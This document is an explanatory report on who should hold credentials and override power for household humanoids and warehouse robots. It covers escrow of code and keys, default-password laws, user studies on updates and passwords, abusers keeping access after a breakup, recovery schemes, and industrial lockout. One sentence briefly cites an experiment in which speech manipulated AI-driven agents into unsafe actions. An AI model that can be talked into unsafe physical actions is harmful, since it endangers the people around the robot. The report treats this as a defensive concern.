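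iRobot became a wholly owned subsidiary of Picea when the deal closed on January 23, 2026 (Demaitre, 2026, *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*). *Acquisition Completed, iRobot Outlines Plans for US/EU Consumer Data Protections* reports that the sale had critics in the United States. iRobot set up an American subsidiary, iRobot Safe Corporation, to oversee customer data (Vacuum Wars, *iRobot Establishes iRobot Safe for U.S. Data Governance*). Overseeing data is different from holding the keys that sign software updates, and Picea, as iRobot's sole owner, can presumably decide who holds those keys.

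Emerson Alden, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly argues that keeping data from foreign-made robots in the United States does not prevent manufacturers from withholding updates or deactivating the robots. Alden supports the US restriction on new foreign-made models and sees it partly as help for American industry. The restriction gives little protection to people who already own a Roomba, because whoever controls iRobot can still update the robots it has sold.

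### Running a robot without its cloud

A service can also end while the company stays in business. In *Your Smart Devices Don't Have to Die Young*, Consumer Reports gives the example of Wemo smart-home products and advises manufacturers on designing connected devices that last. The most direct protection is a robot that does its basic work without a server. The owner's phone would connect to it over the home network, and the robot would store its maps and check logins itself.

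Volunteers already provide this for some vacuums. Valetudo is free software that replaces the link to the manufacturer's cloud with a page on the home network, so the owner can cut the robot off from the internet. Installing it can be awkward. One model in Valetudo's *Supported Robots* may need a factory reset after the first installation, which deletes Valetudo, so the owner has to install it again. The list also includes a Xiaomi vacuum with the same 3irobotix hardware as Narayanan's, but many newer models are missing.

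An owner who installs software written by volunteers replaces one unknown supplier with another. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion asked how anyone could be sure that a ready-made Valetudo file contained nothing malicious. Another replied that the robot no longer needed the internet, which limits what a malicious file could send out. That is a fairly good answer for a vacuum, but malicious software on a humanoid could do harm without sending anything out.

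Local operation also has drawbacks that better software cannot remove. An offline robot receives no automatic security updates, so a Bluetooth flaw like UniPwn stays open until somebody updates the robot by hand. A mother at work can't send a remote stop unless the family sets up its own secure connection from outside. A humanoid that uses a large AI model may not have an onboard computer powerful enough to run it. It could still keep a smaller set of functions, including the emergency stop, manual driving, and a way to put down what it is holding. Those should work when the servers close, because someone may be depending on the robot then.

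### Leaving code and keys in escrow

Under an escrow agreement, the manufacturer leaves its source code and perhaps its keys with a third party, which releases them on stated conditions. The deposit has to include the tools and instructions for turning the code into working software, and the manufacturer has to renew it with every major update. Someone should test the deposit by building the software and running it on a real robot. Otherwise, customers may discover after the company has closed that a crucial file is missing.

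The hardest part of the agreement to write is the condition for releasing the code. If iRobot's agreement had named bankruptcy, the third party would have released the code on December 14, even though the app kept working and the company emerged with a new owner 40 days later. Picea might then have paid less or walked away, because competitors could copy the software. Releasing the code only after the service has been down for 60 days avoids this, but it leaves owners without working robots for two months. Even one day is too long for a robot that lifts someone out of bed, so the agreement would also need to provide money to keep the servers running in the meantime.

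Code and keys also need different treatment. Publishing the source code helps repairers find and fix faults, though it helps attackers find them too. Publishing the key that signs updates would be far worse, since anyone could then write software that every robot of that model accepts. Even if the key is never published, storing it with a third party creates a second copy that a thief could steal or a government could demand. It is safer to put only the code in escrow and have the manufacturer prepare a way for each owner to authorize software for their own robot alone.

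### Giving owners their own keys

A robot normally accepts only software that its manufacturer has signed. When support ends, the manufacturer could send a last update that lets the owner add a second public key for checking signatures. The owner would hold down a button on the robot, confirm the change with the existing login, and load the key from a phone. The robot would then accept software from a repair shop or volunteer group the owner chose. Since each robot would have its own list of approved keys, a stolen key would work only on the robots whose owners had added it.

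Robots that were switched off or offline would miss the last update. The manufacturer can avoid this by building the function into every robot from the start and activating it with a dated, signed notice that anyone could copy to a robot years later. But a bankrupt company may have no staff left to sign the notice, so the manufacturer should sign one in advance and leave it in escrow.

Most owners will never write software, so the key is valuable mainly because it lets them choose someone else to write it. American copyright law makes that choice harder by generally forbidding people to break digital locks. Owners of consumer devices may break them to make repairs, but the exemption does not cover selling tools for breaking them. An owner key supplied by the manufacturer avoids this problem because nobody has to break the lock.

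Letting owners replace a robot's software also affects other people in the house. A careless repairer could install software that makes the robot walk too fast near a toddler. Locking the safety controller separately prevents this, but then nobody can correct a fault in the controller after the manufacturer has closed. One compromise is to let owners replace the planning and walking software freely but require an accredited repairer's signature for changes to the safety controller. Someone would have to pay for accreditation, and an unpopular robot may have no repairer willing to apply.

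Owner keys could also help when a company changes hands. Before the buyer took over, each customer could choose to remove the old company's update key and keep only their own. The buyer would take over updates for everyone else. Creditors would receive less from the sale, and customers who left would lose central repairs, but those customers would no longer have to trust a company they had not chosen.

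### How long support has to last

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024), a law on the security of products with digital parts, requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws for a stated support period. The period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Manufacturers must show buyers when it ends. The main duties apply from December 11, 2027.

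The law does not specify what happens to robots that outlast their support. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 robots with five years of support, and owners retire 10% of the remaining robots each year. When support ends, about 59,000 (100,000 × 0.9⁵) will still be running without a promise of further security updates. With ten years of support, the number falls to about 35,000. The manufacturer must pay engineers to maintain old models for the extra five years and will probably recover the money through the purchase price or a subscription.

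When support for a robot ends, it is better to disconnect it from the internet by default and let it keep working locally than to lock it. Owners would lose remote control but keep a working robot, and an attacker would have to come within Bluetooth or Wi-Fi range. Locking every unsupported robot would remove the security risk, but it would also disable tens of thousands of working machines, including some that belong to disabled people who could not afford another.

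The Act also covers security flaws rather than continued service. A manufacturer could fix every known flaw for five years and still close the server that a companion robot needs to hold a conversation, unless a contract or consumer law prevented it. A support period cannot keep a company solvent, but a manufacturer that is about to cease operations must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. The preamble encourages manufacturers to consider releasing their source code to another company or the public when support ends, but does not require it. A family whose robot maker fails in the second year may therefore get only a warning, unless the robot already works locally or somebody has set aside the code and money to maintain it.

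## How households manage passwords, keys and shared access

Owner keys and local servers can make a family less dependent on the manufacturer, but somebody in the family then has to set up the credentials, share them with relatives, replace them when a phone breaks and cancel them before selling the robot. Because household humanoids have only just gone on sale, the evidence on how people manage these tasks comes mostly from cameras, printers, routers and phones. People log in to those devices much as they would to a robot, but a mistake with a humanoid can have worse consequences than one with a camera, because a stranger who gets in can move the robot's arms as well as watch the family.

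### Default passwords and the Mirai attacks

Many early connected devices left the factory with the same login, often "admin" for both the name and the password. Anyone who knew it could get into every unit whose owner had not changed it. *IDIoT* (2017), a paper on securing home devices, cites a 2010 scan of the internet that found about 540,000 devices that still accepted their factory login, or 13% of those that responded. The problem was most common in modems and routers that internet providers issued to customers.

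In 2016, malware called Mirai took over cameras that still had their default passwords. The attackers used them to knock out major servers that translate website names into network addresses. Camera owners had little reason to notice, because the attack harmed other people. In March 2017, the security company Radware discovered BrickerBot, malware that got into devices through Telnet, an old remote-login service, and corrupted their storage. If these programs had infected robots, Mirai would have let strangers override the owners' control, and BrickerBot would have disabled the machines.

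Some home devices still had weak default passwords in 2019. *83 million IoT devices in 16 million homes scanned in largest study* (Elder, 2019) describes a scan by the security company Avast and Stanford University. The researchers tried a short list of common logins on Telnet, a remote-login service, and on FTP, an old file-transfer service. The logins worked on 17.4% of the devices that offered FTP and 2.1% of those that offered Telnet. Only about 7% of home devices offered either service, so roughly one device in a hundred accepted a common login. The scan did not test other kinds of login, so the share of devices with weak passwords was probably higher.

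### Trying to change the default password

Governments have responded by telling people to change the password themselves. *Easier Said Than Done* (2023), a study of this advice, quotes a British campaign telling owners to do so as soon as they start using a device.

Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, gave 28 people in the Netherlands official advice on passwords and updates and asked each of them to apply it to three of six bestselling devices: a smart plug, a hygrometer, a doorbell chime, a speaker, a printer and a camera. None of the 84 attempts to change a default password reached a password of the kind the advice described, and the researchers could not find one on any of the six devices either.

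In 50 of the attempts, the participant found the password for the owner's online account instead, and in 49 of those they believed they had followed the advice. Another 33 attempts reached no password setting. The last reached a printer PIN, which the manufacturer had set and put on a label inside the door for replacing ink cartridges. Each printer had a different PIN, so changing it would have helped little.

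A robot owner could easily make the same mistake. The mother might change her app password and think she had secured the robot, even though its Bluetooth connection used a separate credential she had never seen. Unitree's shared Bluetooth keys were credentials of this kind.

The researchers had warned participants that some settings might not exist, but nobody concluded that a device had no default password to change, and many blamed themselves. People who found no password setting searched for almost ten minutes on average, while those who found the account password took just over three. On the Amazon speaker, where 13 of 14 attempts found nothing, average frustration was 82 out of 100.

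The sample was small, and 22 of the 28 participants had a higher education. The researchers had connected the devices and created the accounts beforehand, so a family unpacking a robot would have more to do. But a family at home could take longer than ten minutes and call a relative who knew about computers.

### What changed after the UK banned default passwords

Stopping manufacturers from shipping shared passwords is simpler than teaching millions of people to change them. In June 2020, the European standards body ETSI published EN 303 645, which sets 13 baseline security requirements for consumer devices. The UK made some of these compulsory on April 29, 2024. Device passwords must be unique and hard to guess, and a manufacturer that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

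DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's technology department, surveyed 33 manufacturers just before the ban and found that 17 already met the password rule for all their products. A separate check of public information on 70 companies found that 32 complied at least partly. The survey probably overstates compliance, because fewer than 10% of the manufacturers on the original list took part, and some declined for fear of revealing that they broke the rules.

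It is much less clear what has happened since. According to *UK DDCMS* (2026), a notice from the British industry body TechWorks, the government was still asking businesses in August 2026 how the law was working. The regulator, OPSS, groups its published enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for device security. It may have acted against a manufacturer without listing the case there.

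The consumer group Which? reports in *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* that it found hundreds of apparently non-compliant gadgets on eBay, Amazon and Temu in the law's first two days. STV News' *Big tech brands selling customers short on security* reports that Which? also checked 128 brands and found that 23% had no public policy on security updates and no apparent plan to publish one. Neither check shows how many devices still had shared passwords.

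None of the six devices in the Dutch study had such passwords, which is encouraging. The researchers chose the devices from Amazon's bestseller lists in January 2025, nine months after the UK ban. Manufacturers may have changed their products for several countries at once, but six devices are too few to show this, and these six may never have had shared passwords. Repeating the 2019 scan would be a much better test.

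Other governments have passed similar laws. California's was due to take effect by 2020, according to VentureBeat. Australia's Department of Home Affairs describes rules from 2025 that require a password to be unique to the product or chosen by the user.

These laws are worth copying for robots because they remove a task that people perform badly. However, owners can still choose a weak password, and the laws cannot protect a careful owner from a flaw on the manufacturer's servers. A rule about passwords may also not cover a cryptographic key like Unitree's, so for robots the ban should extend to any built-in secret that gives access to more than one machine.

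### Reused passwords, two-factor login and passkeys

A strong password doesn't protect a robot if the owner uses the same password on a website that leaks its customers' logins, because a thief can try those logins on the robot's app. *Easier Said Than Done* quotes British and American advice against reusing passwords, but following it means remembering dozens of passwords or using software that stores them.

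A calculation shows how the risk accumulates. Suppose a family uses the robot's password on 30 other websites, and each website has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)³⁰ ≈ 45%

If the family used a password only for the robot, a leak from those websites would not reveal it. The figures are illustrative, and someone would still have to try a leaked password on the robot. But software can test millions of stolen logins with little effort, so a family should not assume that nobody will.

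Two-factor login keeps out a thief who has only the password by also asking for something else, usually a code on the owner's phone. A thief can still set up a fake login page, ask the owner for both the password and the code, and use the code before it expires.

A fake login page cannot collect a passkey, because a passkey works only with the genuine service. The phone stores a secret cryptographic key and uses it only after the owner confirms with a fingerprint or PIN. The family has no password to remember or reuse.

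Both methods work best when each account has one user. If the login codes go to the mother's phone, the grandfather can't log in while she is on a plane. The family may solve this by telling everyone her phone PIN, which also gives them access to her bank and messages, or by turning off two-factor login. Each adult needs a separate login, and people in the room need to be able to stop the robot without logging in.

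The family's passkeys would be of little use if a visitor could talk a household robot into an action the passkeys are meant to restrict. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used speech to manipulate AI-driven agents into unsafe actions. Anyone can reasonably make harmless requests, such as asking for a glass of water, but the robot should require approval from an authorized phone before it follows an order to leave the house or lift a person.

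### Why known faults stay unfixed

People also have to install fixes, unless the manufacturer does it for them. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) reports on a free Japanese website that checks a visitor's home network for infected or insecure devices. Of the 114,747 people who used it between February 2022 and May 2024, the website found insecure devices for 417 and malware infections for 171. The insecure devices were routers, network storage, cameras and firewalls.

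The website then told people how to fix the problem and return for another check. Of the 417 people with insecure devices, 151 returned, and 75 of those had made an improvement. Of the 171 with infections, 67 returned, and 59 of those had improved. The paper's repair rates of 50% and 88% cover only the people who returned.

The people who never returned may have fixed their devices or ignored the warning. Counting them first as failures and then as successes gives the possible range:

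- Insecure devices: between 18% and 82% improved.
- Infected devices: between 35% and 95% improved.

Even these limits are approximate, because an infected device could look clean at the second check if it was inactive. The visitors had also gone looking for a security problem, so ordinary owners would probably act less often.

Sasaki and colleagues surveyed 90 of the users who had received warnings. Of those without a confirmed repair, 56% said they had attempted one. Of those who tried, 17% had not finished, mostly because they couldn't identify the faulty device or work out how to operate it. Of those who had not tried, 30% didn't know what to do. Some also objected to the cost when advised to buy a new device.

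Warnings can also look like fraud. In a larger survey, 8% of the website's users complained that its emails seemed untrustworthy, and some thought the reminders looked like phishing. A robot manufacturer that emails owners asking them to log in and install an urgent repair would have the same problem. A warning shown on the robot itself would be more convincing.

In the Dutch laboratory study, participants' success in checking for updates depended heavily on the device. In 38 of the 84 attempts, participants found the status of the device's own software. In another 19, they found only the phone app's update and wrongly believed they had finished. In the remaining 27, they found neither, although all six devices had a way to check.

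Eleven of 13 attempts succeeded on the camera, compared with 3 of 13 on the printer. The smart plug's menu listed its app update right next to the update for its firmware, the software in the device. Nine people chose the firmware update and seven chose the app update. One participant who saw the word "firmware" on another screen thought, "Maybe I shouldn't touch that."

The large differences between devices suggest that design mattered more than carelessness, which should have made the same group of people do about equally badly on every device. Van Harten and colleagues acknowledge that they favored this view from the start, and they tested each device only 13 to 16 times. But in six attempts, the device either began updating by itself or indicated that its updates were automatic, and all six ended with the right result.

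This is strong practical evidence for automatic security updates on household robots, even when the owner holds the other credentials. It does not show who should sign those updates or whether an owner may refuse a new feature. For example, a family could accept security updates automatically and still decide when the robot gains the ability to open doors.

### A household is more than one user

The person who unpacks a robot usually creates its first account, and the app may then treat that person as the owner. But the robot will also work around children, relatives, carers and visitors, and its cameras will record them. These people need different levels of control over it, and some of them need protection from the account holder.

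Children should be able to press the emergency stop as soon as they can understand it. A seven-year-old might also ask the robot to fetch a toy, but should not be able to drive it down the stairs from a tablet. A shared family PIN will not prevent that for long if the child often sees a parent type it. A parent's fingerprint or separate phone is a better way to authorize an override.

A carer may need more control over the robot than some family members. She may have to move it away from the bed or use it to lift her patient. If an agency sends a different person each week, many former employees will soon know a shared carer password. Each carer should have a login that expires at the end of the shift, with a local way to extend it if the next carer is late. A patient who is able to decide should have a say in who can see through the robot's cameras.

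A landlord who owns the robot in a rented flat has good reason to prevent the tenant from selling it, but not to watch the tenant through its cameras. The tenant should therefore control remote driving and video during the lease, and the landlord should not be able to regain that access remotely.

Guests mainly need the stop button and a way to tell when the robot is recording. A visible camera light helps, but a guest who objects to being recorded also needs someone at home who can switch the camera off. If only an absent account holder can do that, the household has too little control over its own robot.

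More accounts mean more work for whoever manages them. A family is unlikely to maintain a long list of permissions, so the robot should come with a few ready-made roles and remove temporary users automatically. The owner can then add a babysitter by choosing a role and an end time, without understanding twenty settings.

### When an abusive partner keeps control

Removing a former user is harder than adding one. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020), a paper on technology and intimate partner violence, cites a test of 19 popular smart-home devices. Sixteen of them had problems revoking a former user's access, even after the owner had changed the password or removed that person. The devices were not humanoids, and manufacturers may have improved them since 2020, but the same fault would be more dangerous in a robot that could move around the house.

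Changing a password may not remove someone's access, because a phone usually sends the password only when it first logs in. The service then gives the phone a token, which it presents each time it connects. If the service does not cancel old tokens when a woman changes the password, her former partner's phone continues to work. The fault is in the app, since she could reasonably expect a new password to lock that phone out.

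Many devices also have no screen or settings of their own, so only people with the app can see who has access. The paper connects this to unequal power between partners. If a man installed the household's robot and remained its administrator after moving out, he could watch his former wife through its cameras and steer it towards her, and she might not know that his account exists.

A robot should list every account that can drive it or see through its cameras, either on its own screen or aloud when someone asks. Removing an account must cancel its tokens on the server and its credentials for direct Bluetooth control. The app should confirm the removal only after the robot has acknowledged it.

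Even then, a woman without administrator rights may be unable to remove the administrator. A physical switch that blocks remote driving and video would protect her while she arranged a longer-term solution. Anyone in the room could use it, as with an emergency stop, because turning off remote access is much less dangerous than giving it to someone new.

An abusive live-in carer could use the switch to prevent a daughter from checking on her elderly father. The robot could notify the daughter that somebody had blocked the connection, but in another home the same notification could alert an abusive partner and put a woman at risk. No default suits both homes, but letting people choose at setup whether the robot notifies a trusted relative or nobody would help, provided that the abuser does not make that choice alone.

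If anyone beside the robot can fully reset it, a woman whose abuser has left can remove his access without his password. If he still lives there, he can reset the robot again and lock her out. Better credentials cannot make a shared home safe when one person can physically force the other to hand them over.

### Recovering from a lost phone or forgotten password

Families will forget passwords and break phones, and the person who managed the robot may die. Each way back in can also help an intruder. Suppose that, in a given year, a family has a 5% chance of losing the use of any one credential and an intruder has a 1% chance of obtaining it. If these events are independent, the arrangements compare as follows:

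| Arrangement | Family locked out | Intruder gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Password only | 5% | 1% |
| Password and phone, both required | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Both required, but a recovery contact can replace them | 0.49% | 1.01% |
| The same, with a waiting period in which the owner stops 90% of false requests | 0.49% | 0.11% |

Requiring both credentials makes intrusion much less likely but almost doubles the chance of a lockout. Adding a relative who can restore access nearly eliminates lockouts, but it returns the risk of intrusion to its original level because an intruder can attack the relative's account instead. A waiting period recovers most of the lost security. The family has no remote control while it waits, so the stop button and basic local functions need to keep working.

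Real events are less independent than the table implies. A house fire can destroy both the phone and the paper with the recovery code. A thief who takes an unlocked phone may also get into the owner's email. The most obvious recovery contact is often a spouse, whom the owner may later need to keep out.

A hardware key is a small device that the owner plugs into a phone or taps against it. Like a passkey, it does not work on a fake login page. It also still works after the phone breaks. But it is easy to lose, so the family needs to keep a second one somewhere else. Hardware keys suit someone who already looks after important documents, but it would be a poor choice to require them for every robot owner.

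Pairing by physical presence lets someone connect a new phone by holding down a button on the robot, without remembering a password or relying on a contact person. The person should have to touch the robot. Being within Bluetooth range must not count as presence, since someone outside the front door could be in range. Unitree's Bluetooth flaw illustrates the danger. Before granting full administrator access, the robot could notify the existing users and wait a day.

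Physical access is a good way for a family to regain control of a robot after its owner dies, but it protects poorly against theft, because a burglar also has the machine. Mobile phones have had this problem for longer than robots, and their owners now use a remote lock without needing to understand how it works.

### What smartphone locks show about theft

Apple's Activation Lock links an iPhone to its owner's account. If a thief erases the phone, it contacts Apple's servers during setup and won't work without the owner's login. The owner therefore holds a credential for disabling the phone, although Apple runs the system that enforces the lock.

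When Apple introduced the lock in September 2013, owners had to turn it on. Apple made it the default a year later, PYMNTS reports. Every new owner then got what the participants in the Dutch study needed, which was protection that didn't require reading a campaign leaflet or searching a settings menu.

The early effect of phone kill switches on theft is less certain than supporters of robot kill switches have suggested. CNN cited a 40% fall in iPhone theft in San Francisco and a 25% fall in New York. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reports that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22% between 2013 and 2014, while those involving smartphones of any brand fell by 27%.

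For every 100 iPhones stolen in 2013, 60 were stolen in 2014. If iPhone thefts had followed the general trend, the number would have been 78. So something specific to iPhones may account for a fall of about 18%, less than half of the 40% that CNN reported. The difference is slightly larger than this, because the total for all crimes includes phone thefts. Most of the fall occurred before Apple turned the lock on by default.

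Some thieves may have switched to other brands. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports earlier figures in which robberies of Apple products fell by 19% in New York and 38% in San Francisco, while thefts of Samsung products rose. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, said that criminals had learned to choose phones without a lock. If he was right, the lock protected iPhone owners partly at the expense of Samsung owners.

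The New York Police Department's figures show a similar gap between brands. WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) reports that robberies of all phones fell by 16% after September 2013, while robberies of iPhones fell by 25%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cellphone 'kill switch' leads to sharp declines in theft* traces the citywide claims to a joint statement by officials who had campaigned for the technology. The officials' figures support a real fall in iPhone theft but do not show that the lock caused falls of 40% and 25%.

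The early figures cannot show whether thieves later adapted by selling phones abroad or breaking them up for parts. A stronger test would count those phones and follow thefts of locked and unlocked models for several years after 2014.

An anti-theft lock may also deter robot thieves less than phone thieves. A phone is of little use without a network, so it eventually has to contact a server, but a thief could keep a robot offline and still use some of its functions, or sell its motors and battery. A 66-pound humanoid is harder to steal than a phone, though. The main lesson from phones is that ordinary people can hold a powerful credential when the manufacturer turns it on by default and makes it part of normal setup.

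### Selling or discarding a robot

An anti-theft lock that survives a reset can also lock out an honest buyer. Suppose a family sells its humanoid robot and forgets to remove it from their account. The buyer resets the robot, but it still requires the seller's login. A reset that removed the lock would let the buyer use the robot, but it would also let a thief use a stolen one.

Ideally, the seller releases the robot from their account while the buyer is present. The robot should then display that it has no owner, so the buyer can check before paying. If the seller has died or disappeared, the buyer needs a slower way to claim the robot, perhaps with a receipt and a notice to the last known account. The manufacturer has to judge such claims unless the owner left a recovery code with the robot's papers.

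A reset also has to remove the previous owner's access. *RTFM* (2024), a paper on guidance for developers of connected devices, recommends a different password for each device, printed on a label, and a factory reset that restores it. This prevents one default password from opening every unit, but a previous owner who photographed the label would still know the password after a reset.

The buyer should therefore choose a new password immediately after the reset. A robot that creates a new setup code at each reset and shows it only on its screen would be safer still. The manufacturer's service must also cancel the seller's tokens, or the seller's app may keep working after the robot's memory is erased. The test that found lingering access in 16 of 19 smart-home devices suggests that manufacturers cannot assume the tokens will be cancelled.

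Manufacturers that forbid resale still need such a procedure. 1X bars customers from reselling NEO, but some customers will divorce, move away or die, and someone else will have to take over the robot or return it.

Disposal is easier to overlook because nobody is waiting to use the machine. A broken robot may contain a map of the home, recordings, login tokens and the Wi-Fi password. Shark's vacuums stored Wi-Fi passwords without encryption, so anyone who took one apart could have read them. If the robot won't start, its owner can't use the reset menu, but can still remove the robot from the online account and change the Wi-Fi password. Only the manufacturer can make the stored data unreadable, by encrypting it from the start with a key that the service can later delete.

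### The case for giving owners the credentials

The best argument for owner-held credentials is that a household knows things a distant company does not. A mother knows she has dismissed the cleaner, her former husband must not come back in, and her father needs the robot before breakfast. She can change their access the same day. A company would have to rely on documents or decide which family member to believe.

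The owner also suffers directly if the robot fails or a stranger gains access. When households hold their own credentials, a stolen one need not give access to more than one robot, and the credentials remain useful after the manufacturer closes. Remote staff also don't need permanent access to the family's cameras. These advantages are greatest for override, ordinary restarts and deciding who may use the robot, because the right choices differ between homes.

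The evidence on user mistakes weakens this argument less than it appears to. The failures in the Dutch study seem to have come more from missing settings and confusing menus than from carelessness, and it is also a design fault if an account still works after its owner cancels it. Reusing a password against clear advice is the user's mistake, but passkeys can prevent that too.

Even with perfect design, an owner may misuse the robot and endanger people who do not own it, such as a tenant, a child or an abused partner. A household also cannot detect a defect that affects one robot in a thousand. The owner should therefore not get every credential merely for having paid for the robot. The owner should be able to run it without the manufacturer's permission, but not to remove the stop button, disable the force limits or secretly watch another adult.

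### Should owners have to train or hold a licence?

Some of the remaining risk comes from people who operate a robot badly. At a lantern festival in Taishan, China, a Unitree H1 humanoid approached the spectators' barrier and lurched towards an elderly woman, almost hitting her with its head. An Asia Times article by two researchers reports a dispute over whether the robot had attacked her or tripped, and adds that it can be hard to tell an operator's error from a mechanical fault.

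They propose stricter requirements for owners, such as not driving a robot while drunk, on drugs or looking at a phone. There could also be limits on using robots in crowded spaces, near fire or chemicals, and on roofs. They want manufacturers to prioritize operator training, and mention Shanghai's 2024 guidelines, which require manufacturers to train users to operate robots ethically. They do not propose a licence, although their comparison with drone laws makes one easy to imagine.

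A licence makes most sense for someone who steers a heavy robot by joystick in a public place. That person's skill affects strangers who have not agreed to the risk, and police or event organizers could check the licence before the robot enters a crowd. A practical test could cover stopping distance, loss of the radio link and what to do when the robot falls. Licensing would have little effect if faulty software caused most accidents, so regulators should first collect reports that separate driving errors from malfunctions.

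Licensing every household owner is harder to justify. A course could teach people to choose good passwords, but it could not help them if the device lacks the setting they need or still accepts a former partner's token. The owner's licence would not cover a babysitter. An expensive or difficult test could also keep robots from disabled and elderly people, who may need them more than other owners do and drive them manually less often.

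Manufacturers could instead include a short practical lesson in the robot's setup. Before the robot first leaves its charging station, each person at home would find and press the stop button. The owner would then add a temporary user, remove them and confirm that their phone can no longer control the robot. Completing a further lesson could unlock manual driving. This would take perhaps fifteen minutes and would also show if a manufacturer's controls are too confusing for ordinary people.

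## Control by employers, site operators and workers

An employer can manage robot credentials in ways that a family cannot. It can train people before they touch a robot, give each job its own permissions and discipline an employee who lends out a password. Factories have also dealt for decades with powerful machines that start moving while someone has a hand inside them, a danger that is new to most homes. Their main protection is to let the person at risk hold the only key that can restart the machine.

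### One shift in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse has 30 wheeled robots, each with an arm that takes boxes off shelves. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for the agency's inspectors, covers mobile robots of this kind, which can work alone or in fleets. Four people share control of them. A picker works on the floor, a technician repairs the robots, a shift lead runs the fleet software from a desk on site, and a supervisor in another city watches several warehouses. They could sensibly divide the powers like this:

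| Power | Picker | Technician | Shift lead | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a robot | Yes, with its button | Yes, with its button | Yes, with its button or the software | Yes, over the network |
| Switch it to manual mode | No | Yes, with a key at the robot | No | No |
| Enter its work area | Only when it has stopped | Yes, once he controls it | Only when it has stopped | Not on site |
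| Repair it | No | Yes, behind his own lock | No | No |
| Let it run again | No | Removes his lock but does not start it | Yes, after checking the area | Only if nobody is near it |

When a gripper jams on a torn box, the picker presses the stop button and a technician takes over. An older OSHA directive describes a worker like this technician, who adjusts speeds, corrects grips, frees jams and may also program the robot. The technician has to be near the robot to do this, so a mistaken restart is more likely to hurt him than anyone at a desk.

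### Why a robot under local control ignores remote commands

The technician turns the robot's key to manual mode and picks up the teach pendant, a handheld control for moving and programming the robot. He has to back the arm out of the shelf and may need to stand within its reach to see what he is doing. The fleet software lists the robot as idle, with boxes waiting. If the software could send the robot its next job, the arm would swing beside his face.

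OSHA wants the person who programs a robot in manual mode to have control of it and the equipment around it. ISO 10218 calls this a single point of control. While someone is controlling the robot with a handheld pendant, no other source may start its motion or take control from that person. A remote stop should still work, because the rule covers only commands that make the robot move. A remote supervisor who sees on camera that a shelf is about to fall can halt the arm but cannot steer it.

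The robot itself has to enforce this rule. If the fleet software only marked the robot as unavailable, a bug or a stolen login could remove the mark while the technician was working. The same principle applies to the switch that would let a woman block her former partner from driving a household robot.

A pendant controls only one robot, so the other 29 are still driving around the warehouse. The shift lead can use the software to keep them out of the aisle, but the technician should also put up a barrier that their sensors will detect, in case the software fails.

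### Lockout

A technician who has to reach into a robot's gripper needs more protection than manual mode, because a controller fault could still close the gripper. OSHA lists a case in which a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned a worker against a guardrail. To prevent such accidents during repairs, US employers must use lockout, which means cutting a machine off from its energy sources and locking it in that state.

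Under OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, only the workers doing the repair may apply the locks. The technician must first know what kinds of energy the robot holds. He shuts it down in an orderly way, opens a switch that physically disconnects the battery, and locks the switch open with a padlock that identifies him. He then deals with any remaining energy, for instance by propping up an arm that could drop. Before reaching in, he checks that the robot is de-energized, usually by trying to start it.

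The red stop button and the mode selector key do not count as disconnecting switches under this rule because both act through the control circuit. A "lock robot" command in an app would fail for the same reason. It leaves the battery connected, and anyone with an administrator's login could undo it remotely.

A worker who unplugs a machine and keeps control of the plug does not need a padlock, provided that unplugging removes the danger. This exemption is less useful for mobile robots, because an unplugged robot still has a charged battery. Since January 1990, American employers who install new machines have had to make sure that the disconnecting switch accepts a lock, so a humanoid robot for their warehouses should have a lockable battery switch.

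The rule does not cover routine minor adjustments during production, as long as other measures protect the worker effectively. This exception deserves scrutiny because a manager under pressure to ship boxes may call clearing jammed grippers routine if it happens forty times a day, even though a worker's fingers are in the machine each time.

When the repair is finished, the technician clears away the tools, checks that the parts are intact and makes sure everyone has moved away. OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout* specifies that only the person who applied a lock may remove it, and that affected workers must know the locks are off before the machine starts. If two technicians work on the robot, each adds a padlock to the same switch, and the robot stays off until both have removed theirs. This is the strictest form of quorum approval, because every technician must agree and none can approve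 on another's behalf.

A technician may also go home with the key to his lock. Compliance Training Online's *Device Removal* explains that the employer may then remove the lock, but only under a procedure it has prepared and trained people to follow. The employer must first verify that the technician is not on the site, and federal rules also require it to tell him about the removal before he returns to work. These rules keep a missing key from idling the robot for long, but they do not let a manager cut off a lock while its owner is inside the machine.

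Some older switches cannot take a lock, so workers hang a warning tag on them instead. OSHA requires training on the limits of these tags, including that they "may evoke a false sense of security". A "do not start" flag in fleet software has much the same weakness, because it warns people without restraining the robot.

Lockout gives the credential, a padlock key, to the person a restart would injure, regardless of who owns the machine or knows most about it. This is a good choice because technicians know better than any supervisor whether their own hands are in the gripper. A padlock also works without a network, and its key can't be copied remotely. The main weakness of lockout is that technicians have to use it every time, even when the shift is behind schedule. A parent who needs to pull a toy out of a humanoid robot's hand could do something similar by removing the battery and keeping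 it in her pocket, if the manufacturer made the battery easy to remove.

### What robots can borrow from process plants

A refinery cannot give every worker a button that stops a whole unit, because the unit needs what Perez calls a "sequenced shutdown". Federal safety rules for plants with highly hazardous chemicals require written procedures that state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign it to qualified operators.

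California went further after the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, which began when a corroded pipe leaked while the unit was running. Its refinery rule lets any employee recommend shutting down a process because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit has authority to order the shutdown. Employees may also refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious injury.

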